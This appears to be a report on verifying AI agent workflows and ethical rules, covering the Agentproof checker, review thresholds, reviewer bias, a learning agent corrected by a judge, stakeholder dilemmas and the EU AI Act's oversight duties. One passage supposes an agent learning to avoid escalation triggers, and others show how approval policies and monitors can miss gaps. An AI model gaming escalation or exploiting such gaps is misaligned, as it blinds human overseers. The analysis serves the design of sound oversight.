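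Developers often arrange a language-model agent's work as a graph of steps, such as calling a tool or asking a person for approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for these graphs that works with four development frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The frameworks store the steps differently. For example, LangGraph has an explicit graph, while CrewAI has a list of tasks. A separate extractor for each framework converts its format into a common graph, so the same checks and policies work for all four.

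Six checks cover the graph's structure, such as whether every step can reach an exit. In one email assistant, the step that drafted replies had no connection to the step that sent them, so ordinary emails would have stopped there. The checker returned the path to the dead end. To check this small workflow with the general model checker SPIN, a developer would have had to write about 60 lines by hand.

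Policies refer to events such as "the agent calls the deployment tool" instead of a framework's internal objects. The checker turns each policy into a small automaton that tracks whether a run has broken it. The checker can search all paths through the graph before deployment, and the same automaton can monitor events while the agent runs. In a test of 18 workflows, the checker found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten. The researchers had written the workflows to include typical defects, so these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice.

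Here too, the extracted model is the weakest part. The extractors found every step and connection in 27 test cases. But the LangGraph extractor recognises human approval by looking for "human" in a step's name, so it would misclassify a step called "manager_approval" as a language-model step. It might also count a program step called "humanize_text" as human review, and the approval check could then pass a workflow that no person reviews.

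Reusing a policy also copies its mistakes. One sample policy, meant to ensure approval for deployments, is written `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. As Xavier and colleagues define this form, approval must come between one deployment and the next. An agent could therefore deploy first and get approval later, or deploy once and never get approval, without violating the policy. A team that copied it into all four frameworks would have the same gap in each. The structural check for human approval can close this gap by testing whether any path reaches a sensitive tool without passing through a human step.

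### Separate families of rules

Designers can divide rules by subject as well as by setting. In *AgentVerify*, Fang writes separate specifications for an agent's memory, its tool calls, its skills and the points where people take part. According to Dantas and colleagues, this approach lets a team update one set of specifications without checking everything again, use it with other kinds of agent, and have specialists audit it separately.

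Checking policies separately can also take far less computation. When Xavier and colleagues join two policies into one automaton, the numbers of states multiply. Ten policies with three states each need 30 states if the checker handles them one at a time, but up to 59,049 if it joins them all.

The main objection is that families of rules that are sound separately may conflict when combined. Suppose a hospital's memory rules require an agent to delete a patient's data as soon as a task ends, but its review rules require the agent to keep the data until a doctor has checked the decision. If the task ends before the doctor has done so, the agent can't obey both. A privacy specialist and a safety specialist could each approve their own family without noticing the conflict. The methods that check a whole set of rules for conflicts can detect it, but only if someone runs them on the combined rules.

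Separate checks can still be useful despite the conflict. If the same model *M* satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂, then it satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂, so an agent that passed both hospital checks on one complete model would have no conflict in any run of that model. Checking each family on its own simplified model, such as a memory model that leaves out the doctor, could miss a conflict.

This also determines what a team has to check again. If the team changes only the memory rules and the agent still satisfies them, the earlier result for the review rules stands. If it changes the agent to satisfy the new memory rules, it has to recheck every family of rules, because the change may have broken a rule that nobody edited. Xavier and colleagues likewise warn that when a framework lets an agent's graph change while it runs, the earlier guarantees may fail unless the checker examines the new graph.

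## Where people must review, and how to place the review

A model checker can show that a light sleeper's new settings would leave a household asleep in a fire, but a person still has to decide what to change. People approve the rules, test them on scenarios, decide the cases that the checker escalates, and revise the rules when experience reveals a fault. Each task needs different information, as these examples for the care robot show.

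| Task | What the reviewer examines | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the rules | The text of the rules | Should a refusal ever delay an emergency call? |
| Testing on scenarios | Verdicts on described situations | What should happen if the person refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds? |
| Deciding escalated cases | One real situation, often in a hurry | Did this person understand the robot's question? |
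| Revising the rules | Past verdicts and what followed | Should a confused refusal count in future? |

### Why approval alone fails

Dennis and Fisher argue against relying on approval alone with the example of the smart home that would not evacuate, since many people might well have signed off its model. The argument they are answering is that a top-down system states its values and their order explicitly, so stakeholders can read them and sign them off. On this argument, the system is then "correct by construction" and needs no further verification.

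People who sign a rule set approve individual sentences, but the agent acts on the combined consequences of those sentences. The rule sets that Feng and colleagues checked used 20 to 33 measures. Even with only two values each, 20 measures would allow 1,048,576 combinations, far more than a committee could consider. Two people may also sign the same sentence but understand it differently. Calinescu and colleagues observe that stakeholders without technical training often propose technically infeasible requirements, while engineers overlook subtleties in the rules. They also find it hard to tell when a rule set is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop.

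Scenario testing lets reviewers see some of the consequences before they sign. They should write down the verdict they expect before they see the checker's, because a plausible explanation can make a bad verdict look acceptable. A checker can help choose the scenarios by supplying runs that break a stated property, or pairs of situations that differ in one fact and get opposite verdicts. If the reviewer and the checker disagree, the fault may lie in a rule, a label or the reviewer's expectation. Once people have settled the answer, they can add the scenario to a permanent set that the checker reruns after every revision.

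People still need to approve the rules, because good results on test scenarios don't give anyone the authority to set the rules. Asking for approval also brings out objections of principle. For example, a patients' group might object to any robot that can override a patient's refusal, however well it handled the scenarios.

### When a checker should ask a person

A running agent needs a list of conditions under which it must escalate to a person. A checker can detect some of these conditions on its own, but others depend on information that someone has to supply.

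| Trigger | Can the checker detect it? |
|---|---|
| The rules do not rank the best actions (a tie) | Yes |
| Every available action breaks a strict rule | Yes, if the planner has listed all the actions |
| A label is doubtful | Only if the labeller reports doubt or several labellers disagree |
| The situation is outside the model | Partly: it can notice a missing value or an unknown object, but not a consideration for which it has no symbol |
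| The stakes are severe or the action is irreversible | Only if someone has marked such actions or outcomes beforehand |

Drechsler and Plump warn that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) instead has the agent pick at random when its reasons support two conflicting duties equally, so that it does not freeze. A random choice is reasonable when there is no time to ask a person, but when there is time, it settles a moral question without anyone being told that the question arose.

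People should review high-stakes actions even when the checker's verdict is clear. A hospital can list irreversible actions, such as disclosing a diagnosis, and a monitor can check each proposed action against the list. This takes very little computing and catches some of the checker's high-confidence errors.

Every trigger also needs a default action for the time before a person answers. An agent can usually wait before disclosing a diagnosis, but a care robot beside a fallen person can't wait long because the fall rule allows only four minutes. If nobody answers within one minute, for instance, the robot could call for help, since a person can cancel an unnecessary call but can't undo the harm from a late one. Stakeholders have to approve that default in advance because it may override someone's refusal.

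### How the threshold changes the workload

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. A checker flags 90 of the wrong actions and mistakenly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 right ones. Reviewers get 585 cases, of which about 15% are real errors. Reviewers never see the other 10 wrong actions. At three minutes per case, the review takes about 29 hours.

Many checkers can score how suspicious an action looks, and people choose the threshold above which an action goes to review. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong actions follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the example.

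| Threshold | Right actions flagged | Errors flagged | Cases to review | Share that are real errors | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 73 | 172 | 42% | 27 |
| Middle | 5% | 90 | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| Low | 15% | 97 | 1,582 | 6% | 3 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 413 cases to review and catches 17 more errors, or one for every 24 extra cases. Moving to the low threshold adds another 997 cases but catches only seven more errors, or one for every 142. That is about seven hours of work per error, which is worthwhile if the error could kill someone but probably not if it is a rude message. An organisation should therefore set separate thresholds for different kinds of action.

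### Errors that raise no flag

People also have to review some cases that the checker did not flag, because a checker with a wrong model can report as much confidence as one with a correct model. The smart home's program classified the evacuation as forbidden without a tie or a doubtful label, so no threshold would have flagged it for review.

In the example, 9,415 actions raise no flag and 10 of them are wrong. A random sample of 200 has only about a 19% chance of including any of the 10. Random samples are much better at revealing a widespread fault. If a mistake in the model made 3% of the unflagged actions wrong, a sample of 200 would almost certainly include a wrong action. But even if reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%, which still allows up to 94 errors among the 9,415 actions.

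Reviewers can catch more errors by sampling more heavily where errors are likely or harmful, such as soon after a rule change or where a second labeller disagrees. They should still choose part of the sample at random, because the targeted part covers only the weaknesses they suspect. They also need test scenarios for events that samples may miss. A year of ordinary evenings in the smart home would probably include no fire, so only a scenario with a fire would reveal the fault.

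*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes learning agents that game their norms. Similarly, an agent penalised during training for escalating cases to human review could learn to avoid the triggers for escalation. The number of flags would then fall without any improvement in conduct. Reviewers might notice this if they sample unflagged cases.

### How reliable the reviewers are

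People tend to defer to a machine's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73% on average, while those who received only correct advice scored 85%. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, but the errors evidently still misled some of them.

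Moral advice has a similar influence. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed participants an argument from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants' judgments moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without it. Reviewers may not notice that they are deferring to the checker, so it is safer to record their judgment before showing them the checker's.

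Frequent requests also make approval less meaningful. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. Evidence from medicine points more directly to fatigue. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop.

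Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) suggests that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the coding agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with closer attention at important moments. This kind of supervision works only if a person is watching and can stop the action in time.

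Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested people on an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the example, only about 0.1% of the unflagged actions are wrong, so errors would be even rarer for reviewers of that sample. An organisation can mix in cases with known errors to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss.

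### If people are inconsistent too

People's moral verdicts vary, which might seem to leave little point in sending cases to them. In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put trolley problems to 70,000 people in 42 countries. They found that 81% accepted diverting the trolley to kill one person and save five, but only 51% accepted pushing a man in front of it. The same person's answers can also change. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on different days the same controversial questions about who should receive a kidney, and the answers changed about 10% to 18% of the time.

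Because reviewers make such errors, sending them more cases can make the results worse. Suppose that, in the threshold example, reviewers spot 80% of the real errors they receive but wrongly overturn 5% of the right verdicts. At the middle threshold, they miss 18 flagged errors and create about 25 new ones. With the 10 errors that passed unflagged, about 53 wrong actions remain, compared with 100 without review. The high threshold, which sends fewer cases to reviewers, leaves about 47, and the low threshold, which sends more, leaves about 97.

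If three people with these error rates judge each case separately and the majority decides, the number of wrong actions at the middle threshold falls to about 23. This takes 1,755 individual judgments instead of 585. The estimate holds only if the three make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all see the checker's verdict first.

These figures classify each verdict as right or wrong, which suits a question such as whether a patient understood what the robot asked. A person on the spot may know things that the labels leave out, and can correct a mistake that the checker would repeat every time. When people split almost evenly on a dilemma, a single reviewer's verdict depends largely on who is on duty. It is fairer to settle such a case once, with the people it affects, and write the answer into the rules so that similar cases get similar verdicts. Reviewers' inconsistency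 is therefore a good argument against sending recurring moral disagreements to individual reviewers, but a much weaker one against asking people to check the facts and labels, where a second opinion can correct the first.

### An agent that learns from corrections

Dargasz's reason-based agent turns each correction into a rule. It delivers packages in a simulated world where a narrow bridge crosses dangerous water. It can learn two default rules, with an order between them for cases where they conflict:

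- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

A "moral judge" examines the situation, its labels and the agent's action. If the action violates a duty, the judge returns a pair (φ, X), where φ is the duty and X is the reason for it. The agent adds the rule X → φ if the rule is missing, and ranks it above the rules it just followed. Suppose someone is drowning, another person blocks the bridge, and the agent decides not to push. If the judge returns "rescue, because someone is in the water", the agent will put rescue first in every later situation with the same two labels.

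This makes good use of a reviewer's time, because one correction covers many cases. This kind of feedback also comes naturally to people, since they often give reasons when they criticize. But a bad correction affects just as many cases. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the design, acknowledges that people's feedback may be inconsistent, so the plan was to start with an automatic judge that follows a fixed set of reasons.

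Dargasz also used a program as the judge, so the experiments did not test how the agent performs with human reviewers. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and that the judge ranked rescue first. It then rescued everyone who fell into the water, but consistently pushed the person on the bridge into the water on the way. Another agent, which learned from numerical rewards, pushed nobody. It waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time.

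Dargasz argues that the rival had only learned how long people take to drown in that simulation, which would not carry over to the real world. A robot that relied on that timing could wait too long elsewhere. But the reason-based agent ignored time. When each step brought a 30% chance of drowning, it still gave rescue priority but failed to save the person in most test runs. A human judge might have wanted to say "wait if there is time", but the agent could not learn that exception because the labels covered only whether someone was on the bridge or in the water. Reviewers therefore must be able to propose new labels as well as new rules.

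Dargasz leaves open who should be the judge. Relying on public opinion would make popularity the standard of right and wrong, so Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent with some widely accepted reasons. Whoever corrects the agent, a single reviewer's correction should probably count only as a proposal. The checker can test it for conflicts and rerun the permanent scenarios, and then the people who approved the original rules can decide whether to adopt it. If two reviewers give opposite orders for the same reasons, that contradiction should also go to the people who approved the rules.

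*Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues) describes a monitor for customer-service chats that leaves out this approval step. One agent translates a reply from an employee or chatbot into logic, another judges it by the company's code of ethics, and a third notifies the sender of any violation. When the judging agent's solver finds no answer set, the agent learns a rule from examples and stores it. This works if the existing rules don't cover the case, but a solver can also find no answer set because existing rules contradict each other. Someone then has to decide which of those rules should give way, so a person should look at the case before the program stores anything.

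### Settling disagreements between stakeholders in advance

Several stakeholders may have a legitimate claim to judge the same agent. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Jiminy Advisor* that these stakeholders can't advise every copy of the agent in real time. The paper's advisor instead represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and builds arguments from those norms. An argument is accepted if nothing defeats it or if other accepted arguments defeat every argument that attacks it. The advisor looks for a recommendation at four levels and can stop at the first that leaves no dilemma.

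Their example is a smart speaker that overhears signs of a serious threat to society. The household wants its privacy protected but also such threats reported. The manufacturer must obey the law, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if it does business in Norway. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a threat.

| Level | What the advisor compares | Result |
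|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's own conclusions | The law, the household's privacy and the manufacturer's data collection all conflict |
| 2 | All the arguments together | Either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Arguments that combine norms from different stakeholders | Three options, because a duty to follow the GDPR now appears |
| 4 | Rules for which stakeholder takes priority | Obey the law, follow the GDPR and report the threat |

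The new duty at level 3 arises because a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there under the manufacturer's norms, and the GDPR applies to such business under the law's norms. Combining expertise therefore makes this dilemma worse. In a variant where the law instead permits the speaker not to protect privacy, level 3 fully resolves the dilemma.

The original case depends on the priority rules at level 4. They rank the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects data, the law above the household if the speaker has detected a threat, and the household above the law if it has not. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given, but the rules determine whose view prevails, so they need at least as much human review as the stakeholders' norms. The recommendation also drops the duty to protect privacy while keeping the duty to follow a privacy law, because the model treats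 obeying the law and protecting privacy as incompatible. A stakeholder who approved every norm could easily be surprised by that result.

The advisor can at least trace its recommendation to the norms behind it and explain what defeated the alternatives. In a shorter account, Liao and colleagues argue that designers should not simply settle the dilemmas before deployment and leave out the advisor. Stakeholders change over an agent's lifetime, they say, and the advisor lets designers add or remove them while keeping track of who supported which decision.

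Some dilemmas may remain unresolved after all four levels. The advisor could then let the agent choose or pass on the duties from one set of compatible options. Liao and colleagues don't recommend either approach for every case. Letting the agent choose seems acceptable for minor matters. When the stakes are severe, an unresolved dilemma should trigger escalation, with a default action the stakeholders have already approved.

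### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
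- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

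Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, and it sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer. But an organisation that gave one person all 585 cases in a day would struggle to call the oversight effective, because the work would take 29 hours. Reviewers would also find a bare verdict of "permitted" hard to interpret, so a checker should report which rules and labels produced it.

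These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it changed the timetable for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.
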